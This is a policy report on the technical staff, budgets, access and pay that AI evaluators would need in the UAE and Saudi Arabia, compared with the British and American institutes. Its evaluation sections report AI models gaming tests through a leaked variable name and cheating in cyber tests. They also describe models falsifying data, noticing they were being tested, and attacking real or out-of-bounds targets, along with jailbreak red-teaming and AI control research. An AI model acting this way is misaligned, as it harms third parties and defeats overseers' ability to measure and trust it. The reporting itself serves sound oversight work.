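# Technical talent for AI oversight in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

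## What AI oversight needs and who would do it in the two states

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia are Gulf monarchies that have made artificial intelligence (AI) a large part of their plans to make their economies less dependent on oil. Both develop AI models, use AI in government, and are building very large data centres with foreign partners. Overseeing this activity requires, among other things, people who can test models themselves instead of relying on developers' claims.

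An evaluator is a person or body that tests what an AI model can do and how safely it behaves. Governments began this work only recently. The best-known government evaluators, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

### One model through a test

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how both the company and several outside groups tested it.

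The work starts with access to the model. The public version of Astra has several layers of filters that hide what the underlying model can do. Evaluators therefore want pre-release access, meaning the developer's permission to test a model before its public release, preferably in a version with fewer safeguards. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received unreleased versions of Astra, including a "helpful-only" one without the usual refusals on biology. SecureBio ran its capability tests with OpenAI's blocking filters off. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days of access. On two of them, it could run Astra at high volume and read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

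Even the American government gets such access by agreement with each developer. CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The companies may supply models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Next the evaluator chooses or builds tests. Many are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could give serious help with, for example, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some are public, such as ExploitBench, which presents a model with 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. On one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in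 using a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI concluded that Astra's exposure to old vulnerabilities may have inflated the score, and its staff put together a new set of flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended.

AISI also built a new simulation because models had recently attacked real open-source software projects. In it, a model faces a hard security exercise after earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left open by accident. Such work takes a lot of specialist time. In 2024 AISI estimated that its test suites had taken thousands of hours of work. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the 322 virology questions that OpenAI used to test Astra.

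A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the tester failed to bring it out. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, extra tools, more computing time or a version that does not refuse. On a 60-question test of the practical know-how behind biological threats, Astra scored 63%, well under the expert baseline of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a success, the score rose to 90%, above that safety threshold. AISI also found in mid-2026 that raising the usual caps on computing budgets changes the measured capability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. OpenAI treats its results on Astra as a lower bound on the model's ability.

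A body that evaluates AI models needs security engineers as well as people who understand models, because testing a model at full strength can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, AI agents in one of the British institute's cyber exercises, running with filters off and with access to the internet, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that staff stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, then reviewed all 122 by hand and with automated scanning.

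Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave or fail, to find its weaknesses. Much of the red-teaming of Astra was a search for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its refusals. Four private firms tried, using a special connection that showed them which layer of protection had blocked each attempt, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and the company added defences. The in-house team could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, and it had far more computing power than most outsiders could get. One measured part of its automated effort used an estimated 200,000 hours on an A100-class chip, which would take a single chip about 23 years.

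Somebody then has to read the transcripts. Every attempt produces one, containing the task, the model's comments, the commands it issued and their output. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes a review by AISI staff of 6,390 attempts at 71 security tasks by agents based on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another triggered its provider's policy filter in 30%. Anyone who saw only the pass rates would have mistaken both problems for a lack of skill.

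Transcripts can also expose a bad test. One of OpenAI's protein exercises was meant to hide from the model how many of five candidates were correct, but the name of a variable in the set-up contained "single_true", and some interim versions of the model worked out the number from it. OpenAI has retired that test. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Before an attack, its written reasoning often discussed whether the target was out of bounds. The reasoning also often mentioned that the scenario might be a simulation, and AISI could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

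Interpreting a test result is harder than producing one. In one of Apollo's exercises, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way, because it had little time and because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

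External and internal tests of Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks gave different results. Irregular, an outside security firm, recorded 86 successes in 226 challenges on real software and hardware, but none against a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts let Astra run for long periods with up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on the current release of a widely used browser after 41 hours, and one on a hardened operating system in less than 12. OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger thresholds in its framework, and released it with stronger safeguards. An overseer with only Irregular's findings would have had much weaker grounds for that rating.

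### Work that is easily confused with evaluation

Counts of people "trained in AI" often combine evaluators with three other groups. Policy writers decide what developers ought to do. Paperwork auditors use documents to check whether a company did what it promised. Users of AI tools, such as civil servants who summarise letters with a chatbot, may be very good at their jobs without knowing how to test the tools.

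The UAE's National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy requires work from more than one of these groups. According to the UAE government's summary, organisations must keep an accurate inventory of their AI systems, which an auditor can verify from a desk. They must also ensure reliability through "comprehensive testing and validation", which involves running the systems and trying to make them fail. A training programme can produce thousands of competent users without producing anyone who could have built AISI's simulation.

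### The developers

Four domestic developers matter most here. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a public university in Abu Dhabi, teaches students and builds models. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon models. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, the main company is HUMAIN, which is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund and plans more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

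Foreign developers arrive with the data centres. In May 2025, the UAE and US presidents unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, backed by a consortium that G42 leads (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster whose partners include Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gave 2026 as the date for the first 200 megawatts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres, lists OpenAI as the user and G42 as the likely owner of the chips. Amazon also has cloud data centres in the UAE. Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026) reports a further series of OpenAI agreements in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, some for public-sector uses.

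The domestic models are generally easier to test because MBZUAI and the Technology Innovation Institute have published the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) of many of their models. Anyone with the weights can run the model, modify it and remove its refusals. The most capable models are closed, and outsiders can reach them only through interfaces that the developer controls, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. Even if a state supplies the land for a data centre in Abu Dhabi and a local company owns the chips, an evaluator would still need OpenAI's consent to test an unreleased model with its filters off.

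Oversight needs also depend on how capable the model is. For a model some way behind the frontier, an evaluator can use existing tests. The British and American institutes did roughly this with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model came out. They ran ExploitBench and an existing simulation of a company network, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished the attack once. The institutes judged that it could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but cautioned that their simulation has no active defenders.

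Such tests measure a mid-range model's capability quickly and cheaply. AISI put the price of one long run on the same simulated network at about $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models and $1.19 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. Astra has already reached the top of ExploitBench, so evaluators have to write harder tests for it, and they need experts who could often earn more working for AI developers.

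Domestic developers may be more awkward to oversee than foreign ones in one respect. An Emirati evaluator who found problems with a G42 model would be reporting on a company that the national security adviser controls. A warning about an open model also has to come before release to do much good, because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

### The possible employers

Three existing state bodies could employ evaluators. The UAE Cyber Security Council sets national cybersecurity policy and issued the AI security policy described above. The UAE AI Office works on the federal government's AI strategy. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) handles the kingdom's AI policy, projects and training. The UAE also has a new National AI Test and Validation Lab.

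UAE rules such as the 2024 AI charter are not binding. The charter lists twelve principles, including safety, transparency and human oversight. On safety, the UAE government "encourages modifying or removing systems that pose risks", but the charter sets no penalty for developers who do neither and names no enforcer. An evaluator relying only on the charter would depend on the developer's goodwill.

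This raises three questions for the two governments. Do MBZUAI, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia and the state academies produce enough people who can do this work, and do those people go into it? How large is the gap in skill, computing power and access between a Gulf evaluator and the developers it would oversee? Both countries already rely heavily on foreign workers. If there are too few citizens for the job, could the governments trust foreigners with unreleased models and undisclosed security flaws?

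## The British and American government evaluators as a yardstick

Britain and the United States have both had government evaluators since 2023, so there are three years of evidence on what such a body costs, whom it employs and how much it can find out. Britain's AISI started as the Frontier AI Taskforce and launched at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. The American evaluator, CAISI, is a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. Its name has since changed again, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows, because President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". Most published work still uses CAISI.

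Neither body is a regulator. Besides needing developers' consent for access, neither can order a company to fix what the tests reveal.

### Staff and budgets

AISI reports that it has more than 100 technical staff and receives £66 million in funding each financial year. It reached that size in under three years, and its technical team had just passed 30 researchers in May 2024.

A large part of the work is engineering. In July 2026 AISI advertised for a *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* to isolate test environments, protect passwords and encryption keys, and prepare for intrusions. This work matters because the models under test can learn a lot about their surroundings. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a closed test environment. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline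 of some of the institute's research.

CAISI is much smaller than AISI. NIST's *Careers at CAISI* lists six teams, which cover the security of AI agents, real-world use, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier models in general, and partnerships with developers. Congress provided $10 million of CAISI's roughly $15 million budget for 2026, and the rest is one year's share of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

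The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has published the most detailed public estimate of what an evaluator ought to cost. In May 2026 it estimated the cost of the staff, computing and outside help CAISI would need for each task it is given in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. A "limited" CAISI would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write basic standards, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners. An "equipped" CAISI, able to do everything in the plan, would cost $84 million a year, which IFP considers similar to what comparable organisations spend. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on evaluation as Britain does, it would spend $850 million.

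IFP puts the full cost of one technical post at about $350,000 a year, so $26 million would pay for at most 74 posts if spent on nothing else. IFP also adds 10% to staff costs for overhead, then 10% of that total for contractors and grants and 8% of it for computing. Each dollar of staff costs therefore requires a budget of about $1.30 (1.10 × 1.18), and $26 million pays for about 57 posts. The table applies the same calculation to other budgets. The headcounts are this reference's calculations, not IFP's.

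| Annual budget | Posts if staff took all of it | Posts after IFP's allowances |
|---|---|---|
| $15 million (CAISI in 2026) | 42 | about 33 |
| $20 million (ceiling in a House bill) | 57 | about 44 |
| $26 million (limited version) | 74 | about 57 |
| $84 million (equipped version) | 240 | about 185 |

About 50 of the 57 would be technical staff, since IFP expects one support post for every six to ten technical ones. The figure of 33 for CAISI's present budget fits Transformer's comparison reasonably well, since it is about a third of AISI's 100 or more.

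IFP's estimate is probably too low for the testing that frontier models now need. IFP assumes that a set of tests can run for many years without major updates, which frees the people who built it for other work. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests that tests of cyberattacks, at least, become outdated much sooner. AISI has found that the length of the security tasks models can finish on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has become faster.

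The computing allowance also looks small, at about $1.8 million a year in the $26 million version. That would buy about 20,000 of the $85 runs on AISI's simulated company network, which is plenty for routine checks, but it would not cover much retraining of large open models or many runs in which dozens of agents work for days. AISI, by comparison, has priority access to British public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion.

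A new evaluator in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh could save some of this effort by downloading the tools AISI has published. These include Inspect, the software AISI uses to run its tests, dozens of ready-made evaluations and, since June 2026, parts of its wider engineering system. With them, a small team could test an open model competently within months, though the model may have trained on the public tests.

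Money is unlikely to be the obstacle in the Gulf, since even $84 million a year is tiny compared with the cost of a 1-gigawatt data centre. Finding 50 people who can do the work is harder, and CAISI has had trouble with that in a much larger country. A vacancy notice for CAISI's frontier team, reproduced by FreshGovJobs, was issued under a special hiring power reserved for occupations in which NIST has "a severe shortage of candidates".

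### Pay

Most of AISI's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its August 2026 job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*. The salary consists of a base and a "technical talent allowance", which the employee receives as ordinary pay. The base rises from £39,850 at the lowest advertised level to £74,605 at the two highest. The allowance makes up between 39% and 50% of the salary, and is £70,395 at the top level. In effect, it lets the government pay AI specialists well above their formal grade without changing the grades. AISI also pays 28.97% of the base, but not of the allowance, into a pension.

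CAISI offered a research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200 in December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. AISI's maximum is almost the same at $1.35 to the pound. For its estimate, IFP multiplied the top of CAISI's range by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. It still thought CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more to compete with industry.

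A Gulf government could outbid both institutes on salary, but it would find some of their other attractions harder to match. AISI advertises early access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power, freedom to publish and direct contact with the prime minister's advisers. Staff at an evaluator that paid well but had no access to the strongest models could not do the most interesting part of the job.

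### Nationality and vetting

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and it sponsors their visas. For other jobs, applicants must meet the civil service's nationality requirements, for example through Commonwealth citizenship or a permanent right to live in Britain.

Security vetting narrows the field further, this time by length of residence rather than nationality. Requirements vary by job, and some jobs need no vetting. AISI's careers page says that the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually ten. The July and August advertisements, one for a post in the security of the testing platform and the other for a post in the cyber team, were stricter. Both made the appointment conditional on the middle level, known as SC, and said that candidates should normally have lived in the UK for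 five years. A Brazilian or Indian researcher who had just arrived in London could therefore join AISI, but would normally have to wait five years to qualify for a post like these two.

CAISI has a simpler rule. "Employment at CAISSI requires U.S. citizenship", according to NIST's careers page, which makes no exception for technical staff.

Under the American rule, an evaluator in the UAE or Saudi Arabia could hire only citizens, so its size would depend on how many of them universities train and how many stay in the field. Under the British rule, it could hire almost anyone and reserve the most sensitive work for people who had lived in the country for years. It would still need a vetting service that could check a candidate's earlier life abroad.

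### Leaders and their departures

AISI recruited most of its leaders from leading AI companies and British intelligence. In mid-2026 its interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI. Chris Summerfield, a research director, had worked at DeepMind and Oxford. The chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor.

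By November two of them had left their full-time posts. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start a nonprofit to research alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. He remains an adviser. Leung gave up her job at the end of September because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now AISI's vice-chair and holds a part-time fellowship at Stanford. AISI's careers page also describes Yarin Gal, a professor, as a former research director, but gives no date or reason for his departure. AISI's *Current openings at AI Security Institute*, from October 2026, invites people to express interest in a research director post.

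The departures show how much such a body depends on a few people, though nothing in these accounts suggests that a developer lured anyone away with money. Irving had advised on most of AISI's research teams, and few candidates to replace him have run safety research inside two leading developers, as he had. A Gulf evaluator that depended on three or four senior recruits would have the same problem, with fewer capable staff below them to take over.

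CAISI's troubles have been more political. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, leaving the centre without a permanent leader (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The centre kept strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI.

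A capable team also needs officials in government who want its findings. CAISI's expertise gave it little influence. It seems to have tested one of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, only days before the administration restricted both. Transformer concluded that the results had little effect on the decision, which presidential advisers and cabinet members fought over. Like CAISI, AISI has no regulatory powers, but it works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung advised the prime minister while she ran its technical side. Irving recalled that in his first few days AISI asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of promises by AI companies.

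Publication has suffered too. After reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to officials asking them to let it publish where possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). An executive order of 2 June had already directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3. Less is public about its work on American models. According to Transformer, the documents that accompanied GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from CAISI.

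The White House finished a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models in August 2026, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it. A foreign government that wants to copy the American system can therefore see only part of it.

### How far evaluators lag behind developers

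The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defends the country's power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. According to IFP, it still had no access to Claude Mythos weeks after Anthropic released the model, even though Mythos marked a jump in AI's ability to carry out large cyberattacks. The White House hurriedly created a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Britain's AISI, meanwhile, tested Mythos Preview and published its results. Anthropic being based in the US did not guarantee access for every US agency that needed it, so hosting a data centre is unlikely to guarantee access for the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

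An overseer may want information about the developer as well as access to its models, such as whether AI is now speeding up the company's research. METR, an independent evaluation group, spent eleven weeks on that question at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

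METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

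This was unusually deep access for an outsider, but METR could not move freely through Anthropic's internal systems or use its unreleased models without restriction. Anthropic also had the right to remove non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible commercial reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But a government that reads the assessment has to take much of it on trust unless it has its own people inside the company under a similar agreement.

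METR's review was still worth doing. METR read a private version of the risk report Anthropic had published in August, along with the internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. If Anthropic really is progressing at twice its former speed, a 16-week delay now leaves an overseer as far behind as a 32-week delay did before.

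Better access would not solve every problem. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so a pass may not show the skill the test was meant to measure. Evaluators therefore have to get better at detecting cheating as well as at measuring ability.

Irving's experience suggests that companies have the advantage in only some kinds of research. When he left DeepMind, he expected most useful safety work to stay inside the companies, where researchers have the strongest models and the most computing power. He later called this "a bad take". AISI began to study AI control, which means limiting the damage a model could do even if it worked against its operators. No developer had such defences in place yet, so AISI's researchers had to simulate the defences in order to attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors for this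 purpose. Irving still thinks that work on large-scale training, or on the inner workings of the most capable models, goes most smoothly inside a company.

A Gulf evaluator could therefore do original work without catching up with OpenAI, particularly on open models or on risks that developers neglect. Certifying an unreleased frontier model is much harder, because the evaluator would start out behind the developer and probably behind AISI as well.

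### New competition for testers

Demand for experienced evaluators is about to grow. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed on 29 September 2026. Under dates agreed in December, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by the end of that month. Minimum standards for technical controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for completing any work.

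METR needed two and a half people for eleven weeks to examine one question at Anthropic. Doing the same at all six companies at once would take about 15 people, and a proper audit would cover many more questions. The internal teams need staff as well. Few people have done this work before, so the companies and their auditors will try to recruit them from AISI, CAISI, METR and one another.

The pressure will be weaker if the companies choose auditors who mainly inspect documents, or if one firm audits several of them. The published commitments don't rule out either option. But if the audits involve serious testing, the UAE and Saudi Arabia will be recruiting from a small group of people at the same time as six of the richest companies in the world.

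### A checklist for the Gulf bodies

Announcements of new AI institutes tend to list aims and partners. The table lists the evidence that would show an institute can evaluate models. Its staffing line uses the headcount for a limited CAISI. A body that tested only open domestic models could manage with fewer people and would not need agreements with foreign developers.

| Function | Evidence to look for |
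|---|---|
| Staff | About 50 technical employees who run tests themselves, including security engineers |
| Pay | Salaries for specialists above the normal government scale |
| Access | Signed agreements to test unreleased models with their safeguards reduced, and enough time to do it |
| Own tests | Tests that the staff wrote and keep private, and on which the newest models still fail |
| Compute | Enough for long runs by many agents, and for running large open models in-house |
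| Published results | Reports that give methods and scores, including bad ones for domestic developers |

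## MBZUAI and where its graduates go

A new evaluator in Abu Dhabi would probably look first to MBZUAI when hiring its 50 or so technical staff. The UAE government set up the university in 2020 as a graduate school devoted to AI. It is still small but growing quickly.

### Students and staff

More than 400 new students arrived in August 2026, taking enrolment above 900, according to MBZUAI (2026). The university had 365 students in 2024, according to TQ Consulting's *AI Graduate Employment Landscape in the UAE*, a job market study that MBZUAI launched with the consultancy. Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI enrolls largest ever student intake* put the intake at 142 in 2023, 209 in 2024 and 403 in 2025, when about one in twenty applicants got a place.

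The first master's students chose between machine learning and computer vision. MBZUAI has since added natural language processing, computer science, robotics and, in 2026, computational biology and human-computer interaction. It also started a bachelor's degree in AI in 2025, with business and engineering tracks. None of these programs is in cybersecurity or AI safety, although students may study parts of both within them.

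MBZUAI's provost, Timothy Baldwin, told the newspaper Aletihad in 2025 that more than 80% of students came from abroad. Emiratis are still the largest single nationality in the 2026 intake and made up about a quarter of the first undergraduates, according to Gulf News' *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes largest cohort*.

MBZUAI has 140 faculty members, but not all of them work full-time in Abu Dhabi. Of the 24 who joined between January and August 2026, 11 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting (MBZUAI, 2026).

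Five MBZUAI classes had graduated by May 2026. The table combines the university's *2023 Annual Employment Report*, its employment report for 2024, and its announcements of the last two graduation ceremonies, *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed attends Mohamed bin Zayed University* (2025, 2026).

| Class | Graduates | UAE nationals | Nationals who took full-time jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 52 | 8 | 6 |
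| June 2023 | 59 | 6 | 4 |
| June 2024 | 101 | 24 | 21 |
| May 2025 | 104 | 20 | – |
| May 2026 | 140 | 30 | – |

Emiratis made up 88 of the 456 graduates. Nearly all graduates leave with a master's degree. The university awarded 13 PhDs in 2025, including its first to an Emirati, and 11 in 2026. An evaluator needs some PhD-level staff to design tests and lead teams, so for several years it would have to find most of its senior staff elsewhere.

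### First jobs of the June 2024 class

MBZUAI's employment report for 2024 follows the 101 members of the June class for up to a year. The class had 24 UAE nationals and 77 expatriates. Sixty-four graduates got full-time jobs, 32 started PhDs, and one took a gap year. The university had no outcome yet for the other four.

All 21 Emirati graduates who took jobs did so in the UAE, as did 34 of the 43 expatriates who found work, for a total of 55. Only two Emiratis went on to a PhD, compared with 30 expatriates. Emirati graduates are therefore much more likely to take a job than to go into research, and a state evaluator would need people who can do research.

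Four of the 29 employers MBZUAI lists are government offices that each took one graduate: the Abu Dhabi Executive Office, the Office of the Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, the emirate's statistics centre and the Sharjah Digital Department. Three more graduates went to the Ministry of Defence, which appears among the individual destinations but not in the list of employers. None of these bodies has the job of evaluating AI models.

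MBZUAI itself hired the most graduates. It gave research posts to about 17, more than a quarter of those who found work, and several of these researchers later started PhDs. The Technology Innovation Institute, which developed Falcon, hired five graduates, more than the four government offices combined. ADNOC, the state oil company, also hired five, and Halcon, an Emirati maker of guided weapons, hired three.

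Some of these graduates may well test AI as part of another job. An oil company, for example, has good reason to test a model before using it at a refinery. But the most common job titles were AI engineer, research associate, data analyst and machine learning engineer, none of which indicates testing work. The two classes of 2023 went to similar employers, including Abu Dhabi Police, a transport authority and a few security firms, and none of their listed employers was an AI evaluator either.

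### How many an evaluator could hire

A limited evaluator of the kind IFP costed would have 57 to 74 posts. If all 21 employed nationals from the June 2024 class had joined it, and each later class had supplied the same number, filling those posts would have taken about three years and left none of these graduates for ADNOC, the armed forces, the banks or any other employer.

A share of one in ten is more realistic, though still high for a single employer. The table gives both versions. The 2026 rows are based on the assumption that that year's graduates will find work in the UAE at the same rate as the class of 2024.

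| Recruits | People a year | Years to fill 57–74 posts if all join | Years if one in ten joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed nationals, 2024 | 21 | 2.7–3.5 | 27–35 |
| All graduates employed in the UAE, 2024 | 55 | 1.0–1.3 | 10–13 |
| Employed nationals, 2026 (estimate) | 26 | 2.2–2.8 | 22–28 |
| All graduates employed in the UAE, 2026 (estimate) | 76 | 0.7–1.0 | 7–10 |

An evaluator that hired only nationals, as CAISI does, could not recruit enough staff from MBZUAI soon enough to be useful. If it also hired expatriates, as AISI does, it could fill its junior posts within a decade, or faster if it were unusually attractive to graduates.

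These calculations leave out departures. If 15% of the staff left each year, a body with 57 posts would need eight or nine recruits a year to stay the same size. That number equals about 40% of the nationals who took jobs in 2024, but about one in six of all the graduates who took jobs in the UAE.

Some of the 21 were never available to other employers. MBZUAI notes that graduates who returned to their old employers had been on study leave and were contractually bound to use their new skills there. In the first class, ADNOC and the Abu Dhabi power and water company TRANSCO both had employees on such leave, according to MBZUAI's *Emiratis among change-makers of Class of 2022* (2023). A state evaluator could do the same by hiring Emirati engineers before they enrol, paying for their two years at MBZUAI and requiring them to come back. This would be more dependable than competing for them at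 graduation.

The supply should also grow. About 290 graduate students entered in 2025, up from 209 in 2024, and the master's students among them are due to finish in 2027. The first undergraduates will finish after that, perhaps 30 of them Emirati. Even if the number of employed nationals doubled to about 50 a year, recruiting one in ten would bring in five people, all beginners.

### What counts as staying

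MBZUAI often says that between 75% and 80% of its graduates stay in the UAE, but the definition of staying varies. TQ Consulting's figure of "over 75%" includes people who continue with PhD studies. In 2025 the university gave a figure of 80%, which counted jobs, PhD places and startups within 12 months of graduation. A year later it claimed that nearly 80% remain "for employment within their first year".

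The June 2024 class fits the broader definition much better. Fifty-five graduates, or 54% of the class, took jobs in the UAE. Another 16 began PhDs at MBZUAI and three at Khalifa University, also in Abu Dhabi, which brings the total to 74, or 73%. Excluding the five people with no job or PhD place raises the share to 77%. If the claim of nearly 80% in employment is accurate for later classes, graduates' behaviour has changed a lot.

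MBZUAI's figures for its first class appear to contain a mistake. The table lists all six employed UAE nationals as working abroad, but the university announced at graduation that they would work in the UAE. Counting them as working in the UAE raises the share of employed graduates who stayed from 63% to 80%.

These percentages don't measure how long graduates stay. MBZUAI records the first outcome within a year, so an expatriate who takes a job in Abu Dhabi and leaves after 18 months still counts as having stayed. The 2024 figures also predate the Iran war of 2026, which led some expatriates to leave. Graduates who stay for years would be more useful to an evaluator, because the authorities could check their recent history more easily than a newcomer's. After a two-year master's degree and three years of work in the UAE, an expatriate would meet a five-year residence rule like the one AISI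 applies to some posts.

### Pay

Master's graduates of the June 2024 class earned an average of AED 26,000 a month in their first jobs, up from AED 23,000 for both classes of 2023. AED 26,000 a month is about $85,000 a year at the dirham's fixed exchange rate. The average leaves out MBZUAI's own research associates, who hold a large share of the first jobs, and covers only the graduates whose salaries the university knew. MBZUAI also does not separate nationals from expatriates.

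The average MBZUAI graduate in industry takes home considerably more than AISI's lowest-paid technical recruits. These graduates earn an average of AED 26,000 a month, or about £63,000 a year, and the UAE does not tax salaries. AISI's normal range is £65,000 to £145,000. On £65,000, a single person in England keeps about £48,000 after income tax and National Insurance, before any pension contributions, and would need to earn about £90,000 to keep £63,000.

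Experienced staff can earn even more. Graduates who returned to their employers in 2024 earned about AED 45,000 a month, or £109,000 a year untaxed. Someone at the top of AISI's range takes home about £89,000. Pensions narrow the gap, because AISI contributes generously, while expatriates in the UAE usually receive a smaller lump sum when they leave a job. Rent and school fees may narrow it further.

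DW's *How the Iran war has disrupted Abu Dhabi's AI strategy* (2026) describes UAE salaries as easily competitive with Silicon Valley's. That may be true for senior people, but a starting salary of $85,000 is well below the bottom of CAISI's range for a research scientist, before American taxes. An Emirati evaluation body could afford to outbid local employers for new graduates. To hire nationals, it would also have to compete with private firms whose Emirati employees receive a government salary supplement through the Nafis scheme.

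### The job market in 2024

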